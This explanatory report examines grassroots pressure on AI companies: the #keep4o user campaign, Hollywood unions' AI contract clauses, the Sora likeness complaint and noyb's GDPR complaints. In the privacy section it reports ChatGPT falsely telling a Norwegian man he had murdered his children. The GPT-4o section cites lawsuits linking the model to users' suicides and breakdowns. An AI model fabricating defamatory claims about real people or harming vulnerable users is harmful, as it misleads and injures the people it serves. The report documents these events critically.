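# What grassroots campaigns have changed at AI companies

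## How can anyone tell whether a campaign changed an AI developer?

A grassroots campaign is an organised effort by people without formal power over a company or government to make it act differently. This includes campaigns by unions and by advocacy groups funded by dues or donations, even when those groups employ lawyers and press officers. These campaigns have pressed artificial intelligence (AI) developers over pay, privacy, copyright, weapons, safety and the siting of data centres. Companies have sometimes changed their behaviour afterwards, but it is usually harder to establish whether the pressure caused the change.

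### Who campaigns, and whom they can press

Campaigns can target AI developers or deployers. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train AI models. Deployers use models that another organisation built, as a film studio might. Hollywood's writers and actors were striking against deployers in 2023. Studios had openly floated scanning actors' likenesses for permanent reuse, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an essay by a member of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. A strike suits people whose work the target needs soon. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her books sues because she has no labour to withhold from it.

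Many campaigners have no direct leverage over developers, so they work through someone who does. Privacy groups file complaints with regulators, and disarmament groups lobby diplomats at treaty conferences. Bereaved parents turn to courts and legislatures, and neighbours of a planned data centre object to the council that must approve it. Other campaigners confront the developer directly. Protesters gather outside its offices, users cancel their subscriptions, and employees refuse to work on a project. In an early 2026 survey of such campaigns, the British trade magazine Computer Weekly found fan-fiction writers coordinating against sites that host copies of their work without consent, and 339 Kenyan data workers who had founded a Data Labelers Association. It called the campaigns' effect on AI's development unclear.

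Some resistance falls outside the definition because it doesn't ask anyone to change anything. A person might buy an old phone to avoid AI features, or a web developer might trap data-gathering bots in an endless maze of pages. Blair Attard-Frost, a fellow at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, made a similar point to Computer Weekly about what academics call "counter-governance", saying that opting out for personal reasons counts only if it is part of a wider effort to change how AI is governed.

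### What counts as a result

A concession is something the target does that the campaign asked for, in whole or in part. Concessions differ greatly in how firmly they hold, so it helps to rank them. The invented examples below suppose that a group of novelists wants a developer to stop training models on their books without permission.

| Result, from weakest to strongest | Invented example |
|---|---|
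| Statement | The chief executive tells an interviewer that novelists deserve a say. |
| Written policy | The company publishes a rule that it will honour opt-out requests. |
| Changed practice | Engineers remove the objectors' books from the next training set. |
| Binding contract or law | The company signs an agreement with the novelists' union to pay for every book it uses. |
| Enforcement | An arbitrator finds 400 unpaid books and orders the company to pay. |

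The order reflects how hard each change is to reverse. A chief executive can drop a remark by never repeating it. Withdrawing a published policy is somewhat embarrassing, but the company can do it alone. A changed practice is worth more because somebody has done something differently, yet the company can still revert once attention moves on. A contract or a law gives an outsider the right to object, and the company needs the union's consent or a new vote in the legislature to escape it. Enforcement ranks highest because even a contract can go unused if nobody checks compliance or can afford to sue. A campaign with one agreement and an arbitrator's award under it has therefore won more than a campaign with five sympathetic interviews.

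The ladder measures how firm a change is, but not how large it is. A statute that requires a line of small print may matter less than a voluntary decision to cancel a dangerous product. A developer can also withdraw or weaken a concession later, which is called a rollback, so a verdict on a campaign should include its date.

### Did the campaign cause the change?

Attribution means judging whether the campaign, and not something else, caused the change. Nobody can rerun the year without the protest, and the evidence is therefore always circumstantial. Five questions bring most of it out:

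1. Did the change follow the demand?
2. Does the change match the demand?
3. What reason did the target give?
4. What else happened at the time?
5. Did developers that nobody pressed do the same?

If a company decided on a change before anyone asked for it, a campaign did not cause the change. A change that came after a campaign may still have had another cause, so the timing alone is weak evidence. Computer Weekly reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, abandoned Sidewalk Labs, a "smart city" scheme for Toronto's waterfront, "following extensive public opposition". This wording shows that the opposition came first, but not that it caused the decision.

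A close match between demand and change is stronger evidence of influence, especially when the demand was so unusual or specific that the company was unlikely to think of it on its own. A campaign may still have had influence when the match is poor. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* points out that movements can produce results contrary to their demands. It cites research on American poverty relief in which movements sometimes gained more from the state than they had sought, though more often they gained less.

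Developers that the campaign did not target are the closest thing to a control group. The comparison is imperfect because they follow the same news, and a company that sees a competitor in trouble may give in before anyone asks. Similar behaviour across the industry can therefore mean either that the campaign had no effect or that it also influenced companies it did not target.

The reasons people give for a change need the most care, because campaigns and companies are biased in opposite directions. Campaigns tend to claim credit for changes that were coming anyway, since victories help them keep members and donors. *Claiming Credit* (Meyer, 2000) treats movement success as a social construction, which depends partly on who tells the story. For example, Waging Nonviolence states that staff resistance "led Google to back out" of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone warfare,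 without considering what else might have moved Google. Companies prefer to cite cost, falling use or their own plans, because admitting that they yielded invites the next campaign. An admission of pressure therefore deserves more weight than a denial, but less so when a firm says it listened to its customers, because firms like to say that and risk little by it.

Even careful analysis of one campaign supports only a modest conclusion. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies social movements, argues that causal claims from any single historical case are quite uncertain, and that a pattern that recurs across several movements is much stronger evidence.

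### A worked case: ChatGPT users and GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was the default model in the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, with "no deprecation period at all", according to *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (TechBriefly, 2025) reported that OpenAI had wanted to simplify the choice of models for about 700 million weekly users.

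Users protested within hours on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. They wanted the model back, and many also wanted a guaranteed right to choose. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described dependence on the model for work and similar tasks, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the study is better evidence about the core of the protest than about ChatGPT's users in general.

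On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a Reddit reply that the company would restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to support it. Four days later the model was back by default for every paying tier, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

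The case for crediting the users is strong. OpenAI restored GPT-4o, the model they had asked for, a day after the protest began, though not for people on the free plan. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the removal "a miss". OpenAI (2026) later attributed the return to "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", who wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. This was an easy admission for OpenAI to make, but it fits the dates.

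The main rival explanation is that GPT-5 had a bad launch. The component that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer a question broke down on the first day, and Altman conceded, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, that this had made the new model seem "way dumber". Complaints about the fault added to the outcry. But Altman said on 8 August that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day, and a repair would not explain why OpenAI widened access to GPT-4o on 12 August. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that some customers were leaving, which was a separate form of pressure.

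OpenAI was also not following an industry practice. Anthropic had shut off older Claude 3 models that summer, two months after announcing the change, and about 200 people held a mock funeral in a San Francisco warehouse, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Overall, the evidence that users caused the August restoration is about as good as evidence of this kind gets.

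The campaign to keep GPT-4o won a changed practice and a spoken promise, but neither proved reliable. In late September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. In October Altman said that paying adults would keep GPT-4o, at least for now. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, so the promised "plenty of notice" was fifteen days.

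The second protest was larger than the first but achieved less. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, but OpenAI retired the model on schedule. Volume alone clearly does not decide whether a campaign succeeds. The balance between what a company loses if a campaign continues (its disruption cost) and what it loses by giving in (its concession cost) may matter more, and by February keeping GPT-4o had become a legal worry as well as an expense.

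OpenAI's public reasons for retiring GPT-4o were that newer models now had the warmth users missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure somewhat understates demand, because only subscribers could choose the model and they had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat. Even so, 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, gives a different reason from people briefed on the decision, who said that officials had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing among ChatGPT users, and the plaintiffs' lawyers credited their suits with forcing OpenAI to retire the model.

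Both biases affect that disagreement, since the lawyers had reason to claim credit for the retirement and OpenAI had reason to leave litigation out of its announcement. The lawyers' claim is plausible, but OpenAI had already tried to withdraw the model in August 2025, partly to simplify its menu, so it might have retired the model anyway. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic explained that it had retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but would keep it available to paying subscribers, while promising nothing for future models. A developer willing to bear the expense could therefore keep an old favourite available. This shows that OpenAI had a choice, but it is weak evidence of why OpenAI retired its model.

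The users had wanted a particular model, but they influenced OpenAI in ways they had not asked for. OpenAI credits their feedback with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and with new controls over warmth and enthusiasm.

Some of GPT-4o's supporters were still campaigning eight months after its retirement. In October 2026 one proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, so that others could run it without OpenAI maintaining it. 量子位, a Chinese technology outlet, reported the proposal in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). By then GPT-4o was available mainly through OpenAI's API, which lets outside programmers connect their software to its models. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two dated versions of the standard model there on 14 January 2027. In its published policy OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available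 models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It announced the GPT-4o shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, and gave no safety or compliance reason alongside the date.

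## What did Hollywood's strikes win on AI, and has it held?

Hollywood's screenwriters had more leverage in 2023 than the ChatGPT users who wanted GPT-4o back, because studios need scripts to make new films and series. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), struck for nearly five months and won contract terms on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or video. The studios renewed those terms in 2026, and they now run until May 2030. The terms bind only the studios, because the companies that train the models never signed them.

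### How a strike becomes a rule

Before 2023, a writer who objected to AI could ask a studio not to use it, and the studio could refuse without losing money. A strike makes refusing expensive because union members stop writing and picket the studio gates, productions run short of scripts, and films miss their release dates while the studio still pays its staff and lenders. Striking writers also lose income, so the outcome depends on which side can bear its losses longer.

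The Guild's 11,000 members stopped work on 2 May 2023 in a dispute with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services, according to Primetimer's *Writers Strike Ends After Guild Approves Agreement With Hollywood Studios*. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios thought it was too early to tackle AI and preferred to wait until 2026. The strike slowed film and television production, according to DW's *Hollywood screenwriters' union agrees to end strike* (2023). The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, issued a strike order on 13 July and suspended it on 9 November. For more than two months, the studios faced both unions at once.

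Sources give the length of the writers' strike as 146 or 148 days, depending on what they count as its end. Primetimer counted 146 days to Sunday 24 September, when the negotiators announced a tentative deal. Hoffman (2023), in *WGA strike to end Wednesday, members authorized to return to work*, counted 148 days to Wednesday 27 September, when the Guild's leaders lifted the strike at 12:01 a.m.

A strike of this kind ends in a collective agreement, a contract that the union signs for everyone it represents and the AMPTP signs for its member companies. Union members then vote on it. If a studio breaks a term while the contract is in force, the union can file a grievance, a written claim detailing the breach. If the two sides cannot settle, an arbitrator from a list both have approved hears the case and can order the studio to pay. In return, the union largely gives up the right to strike until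 the contract expires.

### What the studios signed in 2023

The Guild had gone into the talks with three demands on AI, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. AI could not write or rewrite "literary material" (the contract's term for scripts, stories and the like), it could not serve as source material, and nobody could train it on work that the agreement covered. The studios accepted the first two demands in altered form, but not the third. The result is Article 72 of the agreement (WGA, 2023).

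The companies agreed that AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer", and that nothing it produces is literary material. A studio therefore cannot give a chatbot a writing credit or treat its draft as the work of an earlier writer. This is less than the Guild had asked for, since a studio may still have a model write a draft, but Article 72 removes most of the financial reason to do so.

The rule on source material is largely about money. Source material is an existing work, such as a novel, that a script adapts, and writers earn less for adapting a story than for inventing one. Under the 2023 contract, a television adapter's fixed residual, the payment for reuse of an episode, was about two-thirds of the full amount, according to the WGA's answers to members' questions. If AI outlines counted as source material, a studio could generate one for every episode and pay every writer as an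 adapter. Under Article 72, an AI outline does not count unless someone has already published or exploited it. A studio could have used that exception by putting its AI story online and then commissioning an adaptation, so the companies also promised not to publish AI text to evade the rule.

Under the contract, studios must also tell a writer that text came from AI if they give it to the writer with instructions to use it as the basis for a script. A producer who passed on an AI outline as background reading could argue that they had nothing to disclose. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, describes the duty more broadly, as covering any AI material that a company gives a writer.

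A company cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script as a condition of employment, but it can require software that does not generate text, such as a plagiarism detector. Writers are more restricted than studios, because they need the company's consent to use generative AI. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright in the script. If a writer uses AI with consent, the result counts as the writer's own literary material.

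Training was the demand the two sides left unresolved. Both acknowledged that the law was unsettled and reserved their rights, so the Guild and its members may still argue that training a model on their scripts infringes rights the writers kept, and the studios may argue the opposite. Fortune noted that nothing stops a studio from training a model on scripts it owns. Each company also agreed to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if the Guild asks, to discuss its current and planned uses of AI.

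### A writer handed an AI draft

Suppose a studio has an AI model write a crime film and then hires a writer, Dana, to rewrite it. In this example, with invented figures, the minimum fee is $100,000 for a full screenplay and $35,000 for a rewrite, and a writer who starts with no assigned material gets a $10,000 supplement.

| | Without Article 72 | With Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| What Dana learns about the draft | Whatever the studio chooses to tell her | That AI produced it |
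| Her minimum pay | $35,000, as a rewriter | $110,000, as the first writer |
| Her credit | The studio could argue that she adapted an existing work | The AI draft has no bearing on it |
| Separated rights (such as payments for sequels), which go to a story's originator | The studio could argue that she did not originate the story | The AI draft cannot disqualify her |

Without the clauses, the AI draft would save the studio $75,000, but under them it doesn't reduce Dana's minimum pay at all. If the studio later brings in a second writer, that writer gets the $35,000 rewrite fee, and Dana's version counts towards the credits as any first draft would. The WGA's contract text includes the same example without dollar amounts, and a second in which a company supplies only an AI story and must pay the writer for both story and teleplay.

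The protection has two weaknesses. It begins only when the studio hires a writer, and Article 72 does not outright ban filming an AI-generated draft unchanged. It also depends on the studio being honest about where the draft came from, because Dana may have no other way to tell.

The strike probably produced these terms. The studios had wanted to leave AI until 2026, but in September 2023 they signed provisions that closely follow two of the Guild's three demands. Studios have long resisted contract language on technology they have not yet started to use, and according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* this reluctance led to the impasse on AI in 2023. It is hard to tell how much the writers' determination on AI in particular contributed, since they were also striking over pay and benefits. The clauses were also fairly cheap for the studios, because they cost money only if a studio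 tries to replace a writer's first draft with an AI-generated one. The studios themselves wanted the right to veto a writer's use of AI.

### The 2026 renewal

The 2023 contract expired on 1 May 2026, and the Guild went into the next talks with a larger demand. John August, one of its negotiators, said that "there has to be some payment for training and AI outputs" based on members' work, according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. He argued that writers have always shared in the proceeds when a studio reuses a script, and that licensing the script to a developer is another reuse. Such licensing was a real prospect, since Disney was already collaborating with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The negotiators said they would strike again if necessary.

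The Writers Guild (WGA) and the studios reached a deal after about three weeks, according to Adamson, writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor. The WGA (2026) announced that members ratified it on 24 April by 4,282 votes to 456, and that it runs for four years instead of the usual three.

All the 2023 protections survived. The agreement that the WGA (2026) published makes one narrow addition on AI, which covers licences for training. A studio must notify the Guild in writing if it licenses covered scripts to an unaffiliated company, for payment, to train a commercially available AI system that the public can use and that creates new outputs. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". A studio would have to give notice if it sold OpenAI a licence to train ChatGPT on its scripts, but not if it trained an in-house model on them or passed them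 to a sister company. A studio that sold a licence could also offer the writers nothing and still comply, as long as it attended the meeting.

The writers asked for payment but got only notice and discussion. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the Guild's summary "fairly light" on AI. Notice still has some value, because writers can't bargain over a licence they don't know exists, and a union that has seen the terms of several licences will be better informed when it negotiates in 2030.

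The writers seem to have settled for so little on AI mainly because they needed money for the Guild's troubled health fund more. The industry was shrinking and had fewer jobs, and care had become so expensive that a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year to cover the average cost of their own coverage, according to the WGA's summary of the deal. The agreement should bring the fund at least $321 million in additional contributions, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The WGA told members that its negotiators had accepted the four-year term to get that money. Striking is also harder in a shrinking industry, because members have less to live on and studios need fewer scripts.

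The studios badly wanted the extra year. According to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, the AMPTP had made a longer period of "labor peace" its top priority in every union negotiation that year, to avoid a repeat of the 2023 strikes. The studios' willingness to pay for that is better evidence of what the strikes cost than anything the unions said.

### The actors' terms

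Under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract, studios that built a "synthetic performer" from recognisable features of real actors agreed to seek the actors' consent, pay them, notify the union and let it bargain, according to *Actors Reach Accord on AI*. To recreate a dead actor who had not consented while alive, a studio needed the consent of the heirs or the estate. If it altered a synthetic background actor to make it appear to speak, it owed the real actor a full wage.

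Some members thought the strike had won too little. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) pointed out that producers could still demand a scan as a condition of employment and could still train AI on performances, with only a promise of regular talks about pay for it. Justine Bateman, an actor and former union board member, thought the union should have blocked synthetic performers altogether, and told colleagues to vote yes only "if they don't want to work anymore". The union's leaders answered that they had achieved "the best possible deal" (Los Angeles Times, *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*, 2023).

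The film and television deal did not cover voice and motion performers in video games, who had to strike separately. Members ratified their new agreement in July 2025, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* highlights its treatment of AI as the notable change, ahead of higher wages and new safety rules. The union's 2025 contract with advertisers includes rules on notice and consent for digital replicas. DLA Piper (2025), which advised the advertisers' side, called it the first major SAG-AFTRA agreement since 2022 to be reached without a strike. By then employers would concede AI terms in negotiations, though the two earlier strikes presumably helped.

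In 2026 the dispute shifted from copies of real actors to entirely AI-generated characters, the best known of which was the "actress" Tilly Norwood. The industry expected SAG-AFTRA to propose that any production using such a character pay the union what a human would have earned in the role, an idea nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". Two studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Much the same objection had led to the impasse of 2023.

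The two sides settled on a test instead. Producers declared that they do not intend to use a "Synthetic" in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a producer must show that the Synthetic improves on both a live performer and a digital replica of a real one. A producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a human must therefore explain why a replica of a consenting, paid stunt performer would not work.

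A producer who wants to use a Synthetic must notify the union and bargain, and if they cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, and a production with sets and crew on hire may not be able to wait that long. The arbitrator can award more than the role would have paid. Otherwise, a studio that replaced a $50,000 actor would owe at most $50,000, so it would lose nothing by breaking the rule and waiting to see whether anyone objected.

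The test is weak because nobody defined "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that the uncertainty deters studios, since they cannot know how an arbitrator will rule. That may be true of the first few cases, but one ruling in favour of a studio would give the others an example to copy. The definition of a Synthetic also leaves out any figure that a real person voices, so a generated face with a hired voice actor would apparently escape the rule. Critics inside the union warned that studios would face little constraint, and that four years was too long to be bound when AI is changing so quickly. SAG-AFTRA cannot call a strike over synthetic actors until 2030, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Just over 91% of voters approved the contract, on a turnout of 19.3%.

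Other terms are firmer. From July 2027 a producer needs a performer's consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language, which reverses the existing rule. The union also won the same notice of training licences as the writers, with the same "if any" qualifier about money. Perhaps the most important term bars producers from using a performer's replica during a strike wherever the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without a term like this, a studio with a library of scanned actors could keep filming through a walkout, and the union would lose the strike threat that won its other terms.

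Crabtree-Ireland attributed the calm of the 2026 talks to the studios' "different perspective", according to an AFP report in The News of Pakistan. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) bargained last, starting on 11 May, under its new president, Christopher Nolan. AI was among the main issues. The guild's new agreement runs from 1 July 2026.

### Has anyone enforced the clauses?

The AI clauses do not seem to have produced a public arbitration award. The WGA promises strong enforcement, but its list of recent actions on AI, updated on 13 November 2026, contains only court briefs, letters, endorsements of bills and replies to consultations. The absence of enforcement cases proves little, because the list covers policy work and a studio might settle a grievance quietly. Still, a union that had made a studio pay a writer for an AI draft would have every reason to tell its members.

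The kinder explanation is that studios have followed the rules. August said in March 2026 that the 2023 protections "have held up" and that studios were not trying to replace writers with AI, according to The A.V. Club. Unions like to report that their victories worked, but August was about to ask the same studios for more, and a record of violations would have helped his case. His remark is therefore some evidence that they complied.

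Even if the studios have complied with the AI clauses, they might have avoided using AI for first drafts anyway. A film is worth little to a studio that cannot stop others from copying it, and the companies were worried enough about the copyright status of AI text to write that concern into Article 72. The contract covers all the major studios, so there is no comparison group.

New uses of AI have appeared that the 2023 negotiators did not provide for. The WGA now tells writers to refuse when a company asks to have AI transcribe a pitch meeting, arguing that a transcript gives the company written material it has not paid for.

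### The companies that never signed

All these contracts govern what studios do with AI. A developer that trained a model on film scripts without asking has not breached Article 72, because it never agreed to it. The studios usually own the copyright in the scripts, so the writers cannot easily act alone. On 11 December 2024 the Guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, urging them to stop the AI theft of writers' work. Its magazine, Written By, described the letter as a call to "come off the sidelines". The Guild has also joined briefs in other people's lawsuits over training data.

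A union can sign a contract with a willing AI developer. In October 2024 SAG-AFTRA reached an agreement with Ethovox, a company building a voice model, that included the union's AI safeguards. But a small company that wants to advertise that its voice actors consented has its own reasons to sign, so the agreement is only weak evidence that OpenAI or Google would do the same.

Performers got results from OpenAI in October 2025. The company had released Sora 2, a model that makes video with sound, on 30 September, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*. During the invitation-only launch, users were able to generate the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his consent. Cranston told the union, SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October they issued a joint statement with OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association. In it, OpenAI expressed regret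 and announced stronger safeguards.

Accounts differ on how much changed. NPR (2025) described "opt-in", a policy that lets people decide whether and how users can simulate them, as something OpenAI had announced in response to such concerns. According to the joint statement published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), opt-in had been OpenAI's policy for voice and likeness from the start. The joint statement is probably right, since the union signed it. If so, the performers got OpenAI to tighten the controls meant to enforce a rule it already had. OpenAI also said it would block well-known characters from Sora's public feed and take down material that broke the rules, but those characters belong mostly to studios, which had their own reasons to press for this.

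The pressure very likely caused the tightening. It came within three weeks of the launch and addressed the specific complaint, and OpenAI acknowledged the failure in a joint statement with the people who had complained. Cranston was not the only one to object. A week earlier, OpenAI had agreed to remove fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after a complaint from his estate. The concession was also easy to make, because OpenAI already claimed to require consent and could hardly defend a product that ignored it.

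The performers could not strike against OpenAI, but they had a famous victim, powerful agencies and a promise that the company had visibly failed to keep. Most campaigners have none of these, and Cranston and his agents only loosely fit the idea of a grassroots campaign. The joint statement is weaker than the writers' contract in one respect, because no arbitrator can enforce it and the performers can only protest again if the safeguards lapse.

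OpenAI's concession did not settle the matter for other developers. In July 2026 Creative Artists Agency (CAA), one of the agencies behind the Sora statement, called on Meta to tighten the protections in its new image generator, Muse, after public criticism (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). Performers who have to fight each product in turn have good reason to prefer a law. California's governor signed two bills on digital replicas at SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles headquarters in September 2024, and the union has since campaigned for a federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from unauthorised AI copies of themselves. The union's open letter had drawn 16,000 signatures by mid-June 2026 (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). In late November CAA's chief executive, Bryan Lourd, was still urging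 Congress to pass the bill while lawmakers debated its effect on free speech (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

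## What have privacy complaints under European law changed?

When performers complained about Sora, OpenAI could choose how to respond. Europeans who object to a developer's use of their personal data can go to a public regulator, which has a duty to investigate and the power to fine the company or order it to stop. These powers come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, in force since 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, and the web pages and social media posts that developers use to train models are full of such information. (Some of the people who wrote that material have brought copyright claims instead.)

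Much of the pressure on developers has come from noyb, a Vienna non-profit whose name stands for "none of your business". According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), noyb has a team of twenty, 5,400 supporting members and 460 pending cases, and its founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, runs it unpaid. Meta put off training on Europeans' posts for almost a year after noyb complained. But noyb has not won its central demand, that developers ask people before training on their data.

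### The route of one complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. But it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with Norway's regulator, Datatilsynet, on 20 March 2025. It relied on the GDPR's rule that companies must keep personal data accurate, and it wanted Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

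Datatilsynet could not decide the case alone, so it sent the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). A company that handles data across several countries deals mainly with one regulator, its lead authority, in the country of its main or only European establishment. For OpenAI, Meta and X, that is the DPC. In November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the complaint as pending.

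The DPC would next send a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, any of which can object. If the DPC refuses to amend the draft, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute. Its ruling binds the lead authority, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *European data protection authorities ask the Belgian DPA to investigate a complaint*. Holmen or OpenAI could then appeal to a national court. In February 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that companies can also challenge the Board's binding decisions directly, The National Law Review reported.

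A single complaint can lead to measures that affect more than the person who made it. In May 2026 Ireland's High Court held that an inquiry that begins with a complaint may end in "system-wide corrective measures", including fines, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026). The complaint in that case dated from 2018. Other complaints that noyb filed against Meta that year were still at the stage of settling how far Ireland must investigate them in January 2025, when an EU court ruled that the EU data board could order a fresh inquiry, according to The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025).

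Holmen's complaint was noyb's second about false statements by ChatGPT. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot got wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it in answers to certain prompts, which would leave the error in the system. The Austrian regulator decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case, and the DPC passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint was still pending late that year.

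### Who may complain

The GDPR lets people complain about the use of their own data and appoint a non-profit to act for them. The non-profit noyb therefore needs a real complainant for each case, and the Belgian regulator argued that noyb was using these complainants as a pretext.

The dispute began with cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking. noyb wrote software that scanned websites for unlawful banners and drafted standard complaints, then found individuals to sign them. One complaint, filed in Austria in August 2021, concerned the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, so the Austrian regulator passed it to the Belgian regulator. The Belgian regulator proposed dismissing it as an abuse of the right to complain, because noyb, not the person it represented, had initiated it.

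The Austrians objected, and the dispute went to the Board. In Binding Decision 1/2026, adopted on 28 May 2026, the EDPB (2026) told the Belgian regulator to consider the complaint on its merits. A regulator that wants to reject a complaint as abusive must prove the abuse, and it should not treat the group's aims as separate from the individual's. The Board found too little evidence that noyb had pursued its own interests at the complainant's expense. It took almost five years to establish that Belgium must consider the complaint.

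In *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*, the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald warned businesses that any activist group can now copy the method. That slightly overstates the decision, since the Board ruled on the evidence in one file and a regulator with better proof could still dismiss a complaint. But noyb's AI complaints rely on the same arrangement between a group and a named person, so if the Belgian view had prevailed, regulators could have refused many of them without asking whether the developer had broken the law.

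### Legitimate interest

A company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. One is consent, which a person must give freely and for a specific purpose. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without consent if its interest outweighs people's rights. noyb gives the example of a bank's security camera. A thief will not consent to being filmed, but the bank has a good reason to film.

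Meta relies on legitimate interest to train its models on Facebook and Instagram posts. A German court that accepted this in 2025 worked through the test in stages, which the law firm Taylor Wessing summarised:

1. The company must have a real interest and state it clearly. Meta's was to develop and market a conversation assistant.
2. It must need the data for that purpose. Meta persuaded the court that synthetic data, for example, would not work as well.
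3. Its interest must outweigh the rights of the people whose data it uses. The court gave weight to Meta's promises to use only public posts, strip out names and phone numbers, and let people object before training began.

A company that relies on legitimate interest may use people's data until they object, whereas one that relies on consent must ask first. In a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany commissioned by noyb, only 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data. If that is roughly right, a consent rule would leave Meta with a small fraction of its users' posts, while an objection form leaves it with the posts of everyone who doesn't fill one in. Meta therefore stood to lose far more by conceding noyb's demand than by improving the form.

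Companies that deploy AI models also rely on legitimate interest. In June 2025 noyb complained in Austria about Bumble, a dating app that feeds users' profiles into ChatGPT to draft their opening messages. According to noyb, Bumble showed users a banner with an "Okay" button that looked like a request for consent, while claiming that its legitimate interest made consent unnecessary. The complainant's profile included their sexual orientation, which a company may process only with explicit consent. The Austrian regulator had not decided the case when noyb published its annual report.

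### Meta's delayed training

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train a language model on Europeans' public posts. Its users learned of the plan later, from an email about a new privacy policy taking effect on 26 June. On 6 June noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. In the Irish complaint, noyb (2024) alleged breaches of about a dozen GDPR articles. In Norway, noyb asked the regulator to investigate fully and to prohibit Meta from training on anyone's data without opt-in consent.

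Noyb also asked regulators to use the urgent procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR. It lets a national regulator bypass the lead authority and impose temporary measures on its own territory, for up to three months, if people's rights need immediate protection. The procedure suited noyb because a company can hardly remove someone's posts from a model it has already trained.

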